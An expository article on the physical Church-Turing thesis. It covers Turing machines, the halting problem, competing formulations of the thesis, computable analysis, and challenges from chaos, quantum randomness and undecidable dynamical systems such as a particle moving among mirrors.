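# The physical Church-Turing thesis: can a Turing machine simulate every physical process?

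## The original thesis and the later claim about physics

The physical Church-Turing thesis is the claim that a Turing machine, an idealised computer with a finite program and unlimited memory, can simulate any physical process to any desired accuracy. It is named after the logicians Alonzo Church and Alan Turing, who in 1936 put forward a narrower thesis about what people can calculate with pencil and paper. Decades later, physicists and philosophers extended the name to this empirical claim about nature, and whether it is true remains an open question.

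The claim can sound obvious to people who grew up with computers, since engineers simulate aircraft and astronomers simulate colliding galaxies on much the same hardware. Nielsen (2004), in *Interesting problems*, argued that it feels natural only because it is familiar, and that many people a century ago would have found it shocking. Most devices imitate only one thing. An orrery imitates the planets but is useless for modelling a flame, so one might expect every new kind of matter to need a new kind of simulator. If the thesis is true, a single design could simulate every physical process, including those nobody has discovered yet, with only a change of program.

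### Turing machines and the halting problem

*On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem* (Turing, 1936) describes a machine that works on a paper tape divided into squares, each of which is blank or holds one symbol from a finite stock. The machine scans one square at a time and is always in one of finitely many internal states. Its program is a table that gives, for each combination of state and scanned symbol, the symbol to print or erase, the direction to move (one square at most) and the state to enter next.

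Turing's first example machine has four states and prints 010101... without end. In the first state it prints 0 and moves right. In the second it only moves right. In the third it prints 1 and moves right, and in the fourth it moves right again and returns to the first state. The digits fall on alternate squares, which leaves the squares between them free for rough notes, though this machine doesn't make any.

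Turing then turned such tables into whole numbers by a fixed code. The table just described becomes 31332531173113353111731113322531111731111335317. This matters because a program written as a string of digits can be stored on another machine's tape as data. Turing designed one machine, the universal machine, that takes the coded table of any other machine, looks up what that machine would do next, records the result, and repeats. Given the right description on its tape, it produces whatever the described machine would have produced, without any change to its own table. Modern computers can run different programs on fixed hardware for the same reason.

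A function is computable if some Turing machine, given any argument, always halts with the correct value. A real number is computable if one machine can approximate it to any accuracy requested, as machines can for π and e. Most real numbers are not computable. One can list all Turing machine programs in order, since each is a finite string of symbols. Georg Cantor proved in 1874 that no such list can contain all the real numbers, so there are more real numbers than programs to compute them.

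Functions can be uncomputable too. The standard example is the halting problem, which is to decide, for every program and every input, whether the program eventually stops. Running a program until it stops confirms that it does, but a program still going after a year might stop later or run for ever. Martin Davis formulated the problem in the early 1950s, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997). Many textbooks credit Turing, who in 1936 proved the closely related result that no general process can tell whether a given machine will go on printing digits for ever.

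To prove that no Turing machine solves the halting problem, suppose that one, A, does: for any program p and input x, A halts and correctly determines whether p halts on x. We can then use A to build a second machine, B, which takes the text of a program p as input. B runs A to determine whether p halts when given its own text. If it does, B loops forever, and if not, B halts.

B is a Turing machine, so it has a program text, b. Suppose we run B on b. If B halts, then A must have output "no", which means B does not halt on b. If B does not halt, then A must have output "yes", which means B halts on b. Both cases are contradictory, so A cannot exist.

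The contradiction depends on B being a Turing machine, which it is only because A is one. So the proof rules out a Turing machine that solves the halting problem, but leaves open whether another kind of device could. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an imaginary accelerating machine that takes one moment for its first step and half as long for each step as for the one before, so it completes infinitely many steps within two moments. The machine writes 0 on a reserved square, simulates a program step by step, and changes the 0 to a 1 if the program halts. After two moments, the square shows whether the program halts. Nobody knows how to build such a machine, and physics may rule it out, but logic alone does not forbid a hypercomputer, the usual name for a hypothetical device that computes something no Turing machine can.

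### The thesis of 1936

Church and Turing were working on a problem in logic. In 1928, David Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann had asked for a method that would decide, for any formula of elementary logic, whether it is provable. To show that no such method exists, Church and Turing first had to define what counts as a method. Logicians of the time used the word to mean a finite list of exact instructions that a person could carry out with pencil and paper, in finitely many steps and without insight or ingenuity.

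Church proposed that the functions a person can calculate by rote are those definable in the lambda calculus, a notation he had devised. Turing proposed that they are the functions his machines can calculate. He soon proved that the two definitions describe the same functions, and both men concluded that the method Hilbert wanted does not exist. The original thesis, which they shared, is that a Turing machine can calculate whatever a person can calculate by rote.

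The original thesis is about calculation by a person. In 1936 a "computer" was someone whose job was to calculate, and offices employed thousands of them. Turing introduced his machine by comparing a person doing a calculation to a device with finitely many states. The philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein later remarked that Turing's machines "are humans who calculate."

Turing's main argument for the thesis rests on the limits of a human clerk doing a calculation. The clerk can distinguish only finitely many symbols, see only a limited number of squares at once, and move only a bounded distance between one look and the next. The clerk also changes one symbol at a time and has finitely many relevant states of mind. A machine can therefore reproduce the clerk's work step by step. Turing wrote that the justification for these limits "lies in the fact that the human memory is necessarily limited".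 Kurt Gödel, who had thought Church's proposal thoroughly unsatisfactory, accepted the thesis only after seeing this analysis. Turing did not regard it as a proof, and in 1954 he said of a closely related thesis that "Propaganda is more appropriate to it than proof".

Every premise of Turing's argument is about a human clerk, so the original thesis has no bearing on planets or atoms. The limits on what a clerk can see and remember do not apply to a planet. A planet moves through a continuous range of positions, and Turing's analysis gives no reason to think that a step-by-step procedure on symbols can simulate that motion. The premises also fail for some artificial systems. In John Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on or off according to the state of their neighbours, all the cells change at once, however many there are. A Turing machine can simulate a finite pattern by updating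 the cells one after another, but showing this takes a separate argument because the system breaks Turing's rule of one symbol at a time.

Church, Turing, Emil Post and others defined computability in very different ways but arrived at the same class of functions. Their definitions were all attempts to capture calculation by humans, and the agreement is good evidence that they succeeded. It is not evidence about what machines in general can compute. In 1980 the computer scientist Allen Newell took it as a sign that the definitions had captured the most general notion of a machine, an inference that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy rightly treats as a fallacy.

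### How the claim about physics arose

Doubts about whether physics is computable predate any standard form of the physical thesis. Bruno Scarpellini, Arthur Komar and Georg Kreisel raised the question in the 1960s, as Copeland and Shagrir (2019) recount in *The Church-Turing Thesis*. Kreisel complained that nobody had evidence that, even in quantum theory, systems with computable descriptions behave computably.

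Robin Gandy, a former student of Turing's, explicitly separated the two ideas in 1980. His "Thesis M", which Copeland and Shagrir quote in *Physical Computation*, reads: "What can be calculated by a machine is [Turing machine] computable". Gandy did not defend it for every machine. He set aside analogue devices, which work with continuously varying quantities, and conceded that the thesis fails for some imaginary machines in Newton's physics, which allows rigid rods of any length and messengers of any speed. For the remaining machines, which are deterministic and move in discrete steps, he proved a theorem from four general principles about their construction. Thesis M went well beyond clerks, but it still covered only devices that calculate, which excludes a thunderstorm on most people's understanding of the word.

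Two papers in 1985 dropped that restriction. Wolfram (1985), in *Undecidability and Intractability in Theoretical Physics*, expected universal computers to be "as powerful in their computational capacities as any physically realizable system can be", and therefore able to simulate any physical system. Wolfram wrote that this would hold if every physical system contains a finite density of information, which travels at a finite rate through a space of finitely many dimensions. The claim therefore depends on substantive assumptions about physics.

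Turing had written of functions that people would "naturally" regard as computable. Deutsch (1985), in *Quantum theory, the Church-Turing principle and the universal quantum computer*, proposed to read these as the functions that a real physical system could compute. The resulting principle is that "every finitely realizable physical system can be perfectly simulated" by a universal machine that operates "by finite means". Roughly, this means that each step involves only a finite part of the machine and follows a rule with a finite description.

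Deutsch pointed out that a Turing machine cannot perfectly simulate a classical system such as a pendulum, because the pendulum has a continuum of possible states while the machine has only as many possible inputs as there are whole numbers. The machine may still approximate the pendulum as closely as anybody likes. Deutsch proposed a new machine, the universal quantum computer, which he described as able to simulate every finite, realizable physical system perfectly, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that he gave no proof of this. Later writers have mostly preferred to keep the Turing machine and ask only for approximate simulation. Copeland and Shagrir distil from the two 1985 papers the claim that a universal Turing machine can simulate every finite physical system to any specified degree of accuracy. This is the physical thesis proper. A weaker version covers only computing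 devices, and a stronger one covers every question one might ask about a system.

Deutsch's quantum computer computes exactly the same functions from whole numbers to whole numbers as a Turing machine. It may be much faster on some tasks, but the physical thesis sets no limit on how long a computation takes, so replacing the Turing machine with a quantum computer matters less here than it may seem.

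Deutsch also argued that the principle is empirical. Calculators can add, he argued, because the laws of physics happen to permit objects that behave like addition, and no theorem guarantees that those laws permit only computable behaviour. If a theory predicted that a certain device solves the halting problem, an ordinary computer could refute the theory by running a program that the device had classified as never halting and finding that it halts. Running programs could not directly confirm all the device's "never" answers, but the same is true of most general predictions in physics. Anyone who trusted the device would do so because they trusted the theory behind it.

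Nielsen suggested using the principle to constrain future theories, as physicists do with the conservation of energy. He also reported in 2004 that, as far as he knew, nobody had settled whether it holds in the two leading theories of the day, the Standard Model, which covers the known particles and every known force except gravity, and general relativity, which covers gravity.

### A tangle of names

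The literature has several names for these claims and does not use them consistently.

| Name | What writers usually mean by it |
|---|---|
| Church-Turing thesis | The original thesis about rote calculation; often, loosely, any of the claims below |
| Physical Church-Turing thesis | A Turing machine can match physical systems, or only physical computing devices, depending on the author |
| Church-Turing-Deutsch principle, or Church-Turing-Deutsch-Wolfram thesis | A universal computer can simulate every finite physical system |
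| Strong Church-Turing thesis | For some authors, a Turing machine can compute whatever any machine can; for others, it can also do so efficiently |
| Extended Church-Turing thesis | A classical computer can match any reasonable computer without an enormous loss of speed |

The confusion affects even specialists. In 2008 Nachum Dershowitz and Yuri Gurevich published a proof of the Church-Turing thesis from a set of axioms about algorithms. Peter Shor, who discovered the best-known quantum algorithm, objected that the axioms cover neither probabilistic nor quantum computation and so are false of the real world. Gurevich (2025) replied in *Basic interactive algorithms* that the proof concerned the thesis as logicians of the 1930s understood it, and that Shor had the physical thesis in mind. Gurevich seems clearly right about this, since the axioms were meant to exclude chance, but Shor's reading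 was an easy mistake for someone who studies physical computers.

Gurevich doubts that anyone has given a convincing formulation of the physical thesis. He considers Gandy's attempt a failure, partly because it left out distributed computing, in which many machines work without a common clock. The objection is strongest against theses about what machines can compute, because those need a general account of what a machine is. A thesis about simulating physical systems instead needs an account of what "simulate" means, which may be easier to give.

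The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy advises against calling the physical claims versions of the Church-Turing thesis, because they are so distant from it. Piccinini (2011), in *The Physical Church–Turing Thesis*, keeps the name but distinguishes "Mathematical CT", which the original arguments support, from "Physical CT". Either way, logicians' well-earned confidence in the 1936 claim does not carry over to the claim about nature.

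### Growth rates and quantum states

The physical thesis is not about running time, but much of the debate around it is, and that debate depends on the difference between polynomial and exponential growth. Let n be the size of a problem, such as the number of digits in the input. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of n, such as n². It runs in exponential time if the number of steps grows like 2ⁿ, doubling each time n goes up by one. For n = 100, n² is 10,000 and 2ⁿ is about 1.3 × 10³⁰. A computer that performs a billion steps a second would take a hundred-thousandth of a second for the first and about 40 trillion years for the second.

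Polynomial time is a crude standard for speed, since an algorithm that takes n¹⁰⁰ steps meets it but is not fast. Its merit is that it doesn't depend on which computer is used. Wolfram noted that the computers people know how to build appear to differ in the time and memory they need only by polynomial factors, so a task that takes polynomial time on one takes polynomial time on the others. Whether quantum computers break this pattern is a separate question.

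Exponential growth is built into the way quantum theory describes physical systems. If measuring a system can give one of two results, such as up or down for the spin of an electron, its quantum state is a list of two complex numbers, called amplitudes, one for each result. The probability of a result is the squared size of its amplitude, so the two squared sizes add up to 1. Physicists work with amplitudes and not directly with probabilities because amplitudes can be negative or complex, so two contributions to the same result can cancel. Measurement changes the state, so after a result of "up", the amplitude for "down" is zero.

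Between measurements, the list of amplitudes ψ changes smoothly according to the Schrödinger equation, iħ dψ/dt = Hψ. Here ħ is a constant of nature and H, the Hamiltonian, is a table of numbers that encodes the system's energies and interactions. Suppose the Hamiltonian only couples up to down, with strength g, in units where ħ is 1. A spin that starts as up then has amplitudes cos(gt) for up and −i sin(gt) for down after a time t. The probability of finding it down is sin²(gt), which oscillates between 0 and 1. The equation is deterministic, and chance enters only when somebody measures the spin.

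Describing two spins takes four amplitudes, one for each joint result (up-up, up-down, down-up and down-down). Three spins need eight, and n spins need 2ⁿ. For 300 spins the list has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ entries, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A Turing machine has unlimited tape and time, so it can handle a list of that length in principle, though this is hopeless in practice. A particle that can be anywhere along a line is harder to handle because it has an amplitude for every point, so simulating it first requires finding a finite list that is close enough to the infinite one.

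## What it means to simulate a physical process

Three different claims go by the name of the physical Church-Turing thesis, and an argument that refutes one may leave another standing. In 2011 Piccinini separated a modest thesis about computing devices from bold theses about physical systems in general. Copeland and Shagrir, in *Physical Computability Theses*, add a super-bold thesis, which they had introduced with Mark Sprevak in 2018. In slightly simplified wording, the three are:

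- Modest: every function that a physical computing system computes is Turing computable.
- Bold: a universal Turing machine can simulate every finite physical system to any specified accuracy.
- Super-bold: a Turing machine can decide every question about the behaviour of any physical system.

The solar system shows how the bold and super-bold theses differ. A program meets the bold standard if it can predict each planet's position on any given date to any desired accuracy. Itamar Pitowsky, a philosopher of physics, pointed out that physicists also ask whether the solar system is stable, meaning that its bodies never drift more than some fixed distance apart. That question concerns all future dates at once, so a program that can handle each date separately may be unable to answer it.

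The super-bold thesis entails the bold one. If a machine can decide every question about a planet, it can decide whether the planet will be within a kilometre of a given point at a given time, and by trying a grid of points it can find the planet's position to that accuracy. The bold thesis entails the modest one, with a proviso discussed below. If a device computes a function and shows the value on a dial with separate marks, a Turing machine that simulates the device accurately enough to tell the marks apart computes the same function.

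The bold thesis doesn't entail the super-bold thesis, and the modest thesis doesn't entail the bold thesis. If someone could build a universal Turing machine with an endless tape, another Turing machine could simulate it, but none could decide in general whether it would halt. The super-bold thesis would then be false, but the bold thesis would not be refuted. Nature might also contain an uncomputable process that nobody could ever use to compute anything, in which case the modest thesis could be true and the bold thesis false.

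The modest thesis also depends on what counts as computing. Pitowsky held that the planets compute their orbits, and on that view the modest and bold theses coincide. Piccinini reserves the word for a narrower class of processes. On the account in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems*, a user must be able to choose the input, read the output without error, repeat the run, and state the rule that links output to input without mentioning the device. The device must also be buildable and reliable. Wolpert and Korbel (2025) show in *What does it mean for a system to compute?* that without such restrictions, many systems count as performing infinitely many different computations, depending on how an observer translates their states into symbols.

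The bold thesis avoids this dispute because it covers every finite system, whether or not the system computes. A computer with unlimited memory would also not be enough to refute it. For these reasons, "the physical thesis" will mean the bold thesis from now on.

### Finite systems, stated accuracy, approximate data

Copeland and Shagrir count a system as physical if it obeys the actual laws of nature, even if it is idealised or could exist but never will. A machine that the laws permit can therefore refute the thesis even if nobody builds it.

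The restriction to finite systems excludes some trivial counterexamples. One is an infinite row of lamps in which lamp number p is on exactly if program p halts. The row displays an uncomputable function, but only because infinitely many facts were built into it from the start. "Finite" has no agreed definition. Deutsch intended his corresponding phrase, "finitely realizable", to include every object on which people can experiment. A workable reading is that a finite system occupies a bounded region, has bounded energy, and runs for a bounded time.

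Deutsch's standard of simulation was stricter than "any specified accuracy". A machine perfectly simulates a system only if, for every way of preparing them and every measurement, the two give exactly the same probabilities for the results. A Turing machine fails this test for any system with a continuous range of states, such as the pendulum. It can also fail for random processes, even if it is allowed to flip fair coins. If it always stops within n flips, every probability it produces is a whole multiple of 2⁻ⁿ, so none is exactly 1/3. Even Deutsch's universal quantum computer simulates other quantum computers only to arbitrarily high accuracy. He claimed perfect simulation only for systems that have a finite list of amplitudes and, like all real objects, interact with their surroundings.

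Nielsen (2015), in *The Physical Origin of Universal Computing*, therefore relaxed "perfectly" to "an arbitrary degree of approximation", and thought the principle probably needs this change to hold. Nielsen also added a separate demand for efficiency. Allowing approximation weakens the principle only slightly, since no measurement is perfectly accurate either.

For the thesis to have content, a single program must simulate the system to any accuracy. The user supplies the starting state, the time and the permitted error, and the program must always halt with an answer within that error. If the thesis allowed a different program for each case, it would be true whatever the laws of physics were, because the correct answer to six decimal places for one system, starting state and moment is a finite string of digits, and some program prints that string.

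The starting state of a physical process generally consists of real numbers with endless digits, which nobody can measure or write down in full. A program that simulates the process therefore has to work out how accurately it needs the starting state, request the data to that accuracy, and calculate from the finite numbers it receives. Mathematicians have an exact theory of this kind of calculation.

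### Computable numbers and computable functions

A real number r is computable if some Turing machine, given any whole number n, halts with a fraction within 2⁻ⁿ of r. Turing first required the machine to print the digits of r, but he revised this definition in 1937. *Computability and analysis* (Avigad and Brattka, 2012) explains why. Suppose the approximations to a number begin 1/2, 1/2, 1/2. The first binary digit is 0 if the number is slightly below one half and 1 if it is slightly above. However many halves the machine has received, a later approximation may show that the number is above or below one half, so the machine can't print the first digit without risking an error. The two definitions cover the same numbers, but no general procedure turns approximations into digits. For a similar reason, no machine can decide in general whether two computable numbers are equal. Émile Borel had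 noticed this difficulty by about 1912, before algorithms had an exact definition.

A function f of real numbers is computable if a machine can approximate f(x) to any requested accuracy, given a good enough approximation to x. Braverman and Cook (2008), in *Computing over the Reals*, work through the exponential function eˣ for x between −1 and 1. To find eˣ to within 2⁻ⁿ (for n of at least 4), the machine adds the first n + 1 terms of the series 1 + x + x²/2 + x³/6 + ..., using a value of x that is accurate to 2⁻⁽ⁿ⁺⁴⁾. The omitted terms contribute an error of less than 2⁻⁽ⁿ⁺¹⁾, and the inaccuracy in x and the rounding each contribute less than 2⁻⁽ⁿ⁺²⁾, so the total error is below 2⁻ⁿ. Chained calculations need a more accurate input. To find the exponential of eˣ − 1, the machine needs x to within 2⁻⁽ⁿ⁺⁸⁾, because the inner result must be accurate enough for the outer calculation.

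In the 1950s the Polish logician Andrzej Grzegorczyk found an equivalent definition that doesn't mention data arriving from outside. For a function on an interval with computable end points, such as 0 to 1, he required two things:

1. f turns every computable sequence of numbers into a computable sequence of numbers. (A sequence is computable if one machine can approximate every member of it to any accuracy.)
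2. There is a computable function g such that whenever x and x′ differ by less than 1/g(k), f(x) and f(x′) differ by less than 1/2ᵏ.

Together these conditions let a machine approximate f(x). A machine can list all the fractions in the interval, so by condition 1 it can calculate f at any of them. Condition 2 specifies how close a fraction q must be to x for f(q) to be used in place of f(x). The machine therefore computes g(k), takes a fraction q within 1/g(k) of x, and calculates f(q).

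Condition 2 rules out functions with jumps. Take the function that is 0 for negative x and 1 for all other x. If x is 0, no approximation of finite accuracy can exclude a tiny negative value, so the machine can never determine which value to output. Braverman and Cook suggest one could argue that a physical device can't compute this function either, and that seems right. A simulation of a ball released near a perfectly sharp ridge would fail when the ball is exactly on top, but so would an experiment, because no experimenter can place the ball with perfect accuracy. Copeland and Shagrir report that the known laws of physics mostly give rise to functions computable in Grzegorczyk's sense, with a famous exception for waves that start in a specially contrived state.

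### Limits without a rate of convergence

Physicists often define a quantity as the limit of a sequence of approximations, such as calculations on finer and finer grids. A machine that can calculate every approximation may still be unable to calculate the limit, because it may have no way to determine how far along the sequence to go for a given accuracy. Turing remarked in 1936 that a computable, increasing and bounded sequence need not have a computable limit, and the logician Ernst Specker constructed an example in 1949.

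Number all the programs 0, 1, 2 and so on, and let a machine run them in turns: one step of program 0, then two steps each of programs 0 and 1, then three steps each of programs 0, 1 and 2, and so on. Every program that halts will eventually do so under this scheme, and the machine records its number the first time. The result is an endless list h(0), h(1), h(2), ... which contains each halting program once. Now add up one term for each program on the list:

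xₙ = 2^−(h(0)+1) + 2^−(h(1)+1) + ... + 2^−(h(n)+1)

For instance, if the list begins 3, 0, 5, the sums begin 0.0625, 0.5625, 0.578125. The sums keep increasing but never exceed 1, because 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + ... is 1. So they approach some limit x.

The number x is the sum of 2^−(p+1) over every program p that halts. If a machine could approximate x to any accuracy, it could solve the halting problem. To find out whether program p halts, it would list halting programs as it found them and add up their terms until the partial sum xₙ was certain to be within 2^−(p+1) of x. The remaining terms would then add up to less than 2^−(p+1), which is the term for program p, so p halts exactly if it is already on the list. Since no Turing machine solves the halting problem, x is not computable, although every xₙ is a fraction.

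The sequence lacks a computable rate of convergence, a rule that gives the number of terms needed for any permitted error. A program that has been running for a long time may still halt and add its term, and no computable rule gives a time after which later additions can't total more than the permitted error. Turing saw that when such a rule exists, the limit is computable. For the physical thesis, then, a proof that a numerical method converges to the true solution must also provide an error bound that a machine can calculate.

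### The objection that most quantities are uncomputable

Piccinini objected that if physical quantities vary continuously, the bold thesis is false for an almost trivial reason. A value picked at random from a continuous range is uncomputable with probability one, so when a stone falls, its height almost certainly changes from one uncomputable number to another. Piccinini concluded that a Turing machine cannot perform such an operation.

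Copeland and Shagrir accept the point for a thesis about exact values, but reply that it does not apply to a thesis about approximation. For example, to find the sum of two uncomputable numbers to within 2⁻ⁿ, a machine needs each number only to within 2⁻⁽ⁿ⁺¹⁾. It adds the two finite strings of digits in the usual way, and the total error is at most 2⁻ⁿ. Addition meets both of Grzegorczyk's conditions. It is a computable function even though almost all its inputs and outputs are uncomputable numbers, because the machine computes the relation between them.

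That answers the objection as far as simulation goes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy still treats approximating physical processes as a different subject from physical computation, and accepts only claims about physical computation as a fair analogue of the 1936 thesis. This is a good reason to keep the modest and bold theses separate, but it is not evidence against the bold one.

If the data are supplied from outside, the bold thesis no longer guarantees the modest one. The digits of a real number can encode any endless list of yes-or-no answers, so there is a number r whose nth binary digit is 1 exactly if program n halts. Anyone who could measure a rod exactly r metres long with unlimited accuracy could read off the solution to the halting problem. A Turing machine that receives approximations to r can still simulate the rod, so the bold thesis still holds, but the rod and the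 person measuring it would together compute an uncomputable function. The entailment must therefore be restricted to devices whose starting state a Turing machine can calculate, or that work just as well when their parts are slightly off, as ordinary computers do.

Nobody knows how to make or measure such a rod. The 34th binary digit of a length in metres represents a distance smaller than the width of an atom. Constants of nature raise a similar worry. Deutsch cited an argument by the mathematician Gregory Chaitin that the first few digits of a single physical constant could encode the answers to a great many undecidable problems. The constants are no problem for the bold thesis if they count as data given to the simulator, but if they count as part of the laws, the thesis requires them to be computable.

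### Chaos

In a chaotic system, tiny errors in the starting data grow exponentially, which makes such systems a natural place to look for a counterexample to the thesis. The doubling map is a simple example of a chaotic system. It takes a number x between 0 and 1, doubles it and drops the whole-number part. Starting from 0.3, it gives 0.6, 0.2, 0.4, 0.8, 0.6 and so on. The map has no jumps if x is treated as a position on a circle, so that 0.999 and 0.001 are neighbours.

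In binary, the doubling map moves every digit of x one place to the left and drops the digit that crosses the point. So if x starts as 0.b₁b₂b₃..., then after k steps it is 0.bₖ₊₁bₖ₊₂bₖ₊₃.... Getting m correct digits after k steps therefore requires the first m + k digits of the starting value. For example, ten digits after a thousand steps require 1,010 starting digits. Since m + k is easy to compute, a program can always compute how many digits to request, and the doubling map is not a counterexample to the thesis. Pitowsky gave a matching figure for a particle that bounces between mirrors. Predicting its position after k rounds to an accuracy of 1/2 requires the starting position to an accuracy of 2^−(k+1).

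Fixing the precision in advance can make the doubling map look harder to simulate than it is. The number 1/3 is 0.010101... in binary, and the map sends it back and forth between 1/3 and 2/3 for ever. Rounded to ten binary digits, 1/3 becomes 341/1024, which reaches 0 after ten steps and stays there. Standard computer arithmetic, which keeps 53 significant binary digits, sends a typical starting value to 0 within about 60 steps.

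A real system may not have a starting state this precise. On a circle one metre in circumference, predicting even the first digit after 40 steps requires the starting position to within about 5 × 10⁻¹³ metres, and after 120 steps to within about 4 × 10⁻³⁷ metres. By Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, a one-kilogram object with so definite a position would have a velocity uncertain by more than 100 metres a second, so it can't have the exact position and velocity that classical physics assumes. Whether the thesis holds for a real chaotic system therefore depends on quantum theory.

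### Randomness

The doubling map can also produce a record that no Turing machine could generate unaided. Suppose the record gets a 0 at each step where x is in the lower half of its range and a 1 where it is in the upper half. The resulting sequence is the binary digits of the starting value, and for almost every starting value it is uncomputable. This does not refute the thesis, because the digits were already in the starting data. A process that produced an uncomputable sequence not already in its starting data would be harder to dismiss.

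Quantum theory, as most physicists understand it, includes random processes. Church showed in 1940 that an endless random sequence of 0s and 1s is uncomputable. There are also far more endless sequences than programs, so the chance that endless fair coin flips produce a computable sequence is zero. Copeland, Piccinini, and Cristian Calude and colleagues have argued on these grounds that the bold thesis is false if some physical system can produce random bits without limit. Copeland thinks that a computer attached to such a system would refute the modest thesis too, but Shagrir, his co-author, denies that the computer would be *computing* the sequence it emits.

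Shagrir seems right about the modest thesis. The user of a random source can't choose an input, repeat the run or state in advance what the output ought to be, so the source doesn't help the user find the values of any particular uncomputable function. But the bold thesis is not restricted to computing, so its defence has to rest on what "simulate" means.

The defence of the thesis for random systems is that simulating one means producing outcomes with the right probabilities. Deutsch's definition already compared the statistics of the machine and the system, not their individual results. *Experiments, Computability, and the Existence of Physical Functions* (Pérez Castillo, 2026) similarly treats a laboratory experiment whose reports vary between runs as reproducible if the distribution of reports is stable, and the corresponding program samples from that distribution. The permitted error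 then applies to probabilities. A sampler is accurate to within ε if the probability it gives to every set of outcomes differs from the true one by at most ε.

A Turing machine with a supply of fair coin flips can simulate a random event whenever the event's probability p is computable. The machine computes the binary digits of p one at a time and flips a coin for each, counting heads as 1 and tails as 0, until a flip differs from its digit. The event happens if that digit is 1 and does not happen if it is 0. For example, 1/3 is 0.010101... in binary, so the event happens if the first mismatch comes at an even-numbered digit, which has probability 1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + ... = 1/3. The procedure takes two flips on average.

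Letting a Turing machine flip coins adds no computing power. A deterministic machine can go through every sequence of flips up to a given length and add up the probability of each output. This may take exponentially long, but it gives the probabilities to any accuracy. One can therefore restate the thesis without coins, as the claim that an ordinary Turing machine can calculate the probabilities. Pérez Castillo cautions that an experimenter, by contrast, gets only samples from repeated runs, which do not automatically reveal the exact probabilities.

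A random process would threaten the thesis if its probability were uncomputable. Suppose a coin came up heads with probability equal to Specker's limit x. After N flips, the proportion of heads would typically be within about 1/√N of x, so a million flips would yield about ten binary digits of x, and a trillion about twenty. With enough flips, one could solve the halting problem for as many programs as desired, with a small chance of error. Like the rod, this coin threatens the modest thesis, and it also threatens the bold one unless x counts as part of the data. The individual results of a fair coin are just as unpredictable, but they don't help solve the halting problem.

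Deutsch raised a different difficulty. In quantum theory, two particles can share a joint state in which their measurement results are correlated more strongly than John Bell's 1964 theorem allows for classical systems that don't communicate. Deutsch concluded that no classical machine can reproduce these correlations, even approximately. This is true of a simulator split into two halves that don't communicate, where each half receives only the measurement made on its own particle. A single program that receives both measurements can reproduce the correlations. For two spins in a suitable joint state, measured in directions at an angle θ, the program picks the first result by a fair coin flip and makes the second agree with probability cos²(θ/2). The physical thesis requires only the right joint probabilities, so Bell's theorem doesn't conflict with it.

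### Radioactive decay as a test

In a sample of 60 atoms with a half-life of one hour, each remaining atom survives the next minute with probability 2^(−1/60), or about 0.9885, however old it is. The chance that all 60 survive the first minute is exactly 1/2. A binary sequence can record the decays, with 0 for every minute without a decay and 1 for every minute with at least one, as in an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

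Suppose first that a simulation must reproduce the exact sequence recorded from the radioactive sample. A Turing machine can do this, because the last atom decays after about seven hours on average and every later entry is 0. Some program therefore prints the early entries followed by zeros forever, though nobody could have identified that program beforehand. To get an uncomputable sequence, someone would have to keep adding fresh atoms forever, or keep exciting the same atom with a laser that never runs out of energy, and it is doubtful whether that is still a finite system. Under this standard, a sample left to decay can be simulated but one that is continually replenished cannot, although physicists understand both equally well.

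A worse problem is that a second radioactive sample, prepared in exactly the same way, produces a different sequence, so by this standard one sample fails to simulate an identical one. A hypercomputer that solved the halting problem would also fail, since nothing in the starting state fixes the sequence. Copeland could reply that such failures are just what it means for nature to go beyond computation, but a test that every possible device fails is not informative about the limits of Turing machines in particular.

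On the sampling standard, the program keeps a count of the remaining atoms. For each minute, it uses coin flips to decide whether each remaining atom decays, then writes 0 or 1 and updates the count. Its records have the same probabilities as real ones, so no statistical test could distinguish them, and the same method works for fresh atoms. The half-life is measured, so the program receives only an approximation. To keep the total error below ε over M minutes, it is enough to know the one-minute survival probability to within ε/(60M). A longer record therefore requires a more accurate half-life, just as more steps of the doubling map require more digits.

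Some physicists hold that hidden facts about each atom determine when it decays. If they are right, the sample resembles the doubling map even more closely. Data present at the start would determine the sequence of decays. A simulator would need those data to reproduce the sequence, but it could sample from the right distribution without them.

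## Questions about simulable systems that no computer can answer

Questions about a system's whole future, such as whether the solar system is stable, can be as hard as the halting problem. A long enough simulation reveals an event that happens, but no simulation, however long, shows that an event will never happen. Sometimes a mathematical argument can show this instead. For example, the doubling map sends 1/3 to 2/3 and back again, so it never reaches 0 from 1/3. But mathematicians have proved that for some quite simple physical systems, no general method can decide whether such an event will ever happen.

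### A particle among mirrors

In *Unpredictability and Undecidability in Dynamical Systems*, Cristopher Moore (1990) described such a system with one moving part, a particle that travels at constant speed among fixed curved mirrors. On every round, the particle passes upward through the same flat square window, and the point where it crosses encodes the entire tape of a Turing machine.

One way to store the tape is in base 3. The cells from the scanned one rightwards become the digits of the vertical coordinate y, with 2 for a 1 and 0 for a 0. If these cells hold 1, 0, 1, 1 and then only zeros, y is 0.2022 in base 3, which is 62/81. The cells to the left of the head give the horizontal coordinate x in the same way, after a few digits for the machine's internal state. Because the digit 1 never occurs, there are gaps between the points for different tapes, and a mirror can end in a gap.

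A Turing machine's next action depends only on its state and the scanned symbol, which the first few digits of x and y encode. The window therefore divides into finitely many blocks, each with its own set of mirrors. The mirrors for a block first move the crossing point by a fixed amount, which rewrites the leading digits. They then stretch one coordinate by a factor of 3 and shrink the other by the same factor, which shifts every digit by one place. When the head moves right in the example, y becomes 3 × 62/81 − 2 = 8/27, or 0.022 in base 3, and x gains the digit that y loses. Two parabolic mirrors with a common focus can do this stretching and shrinking, since they turn a parallel beam into a wider or narrower one.

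This system is easy to simulate. Each round multiplies the coordinates by 3 or 1/3 and adds a fixed fraction, so if the starting coordinates are fractions, a program can calculate every later crossing exactly. If the start is known only approximately, each round loses at most about one digit of accuracy, much as in the doubling map. The loss is often slower because the head moves back and forth and the mirrors undo earlier stretching.

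Let A be the block of the window where the machine's state is "halt". The particle enters A if and only if the machine halts. If the mirrors simulate a universal machine, one fixed arrangement works for every program, and a computer can calculate each program's starting point exactly. No algorithm can decide, for every such starting point, whether the particle ever enters A, because such an algorithm would solve the halting problem. Moore showed that no algorithm can decide whether the particle's path eventually repeats, either. Chaos does not cause this difficulty, which remains even when the starting point is known exactly.

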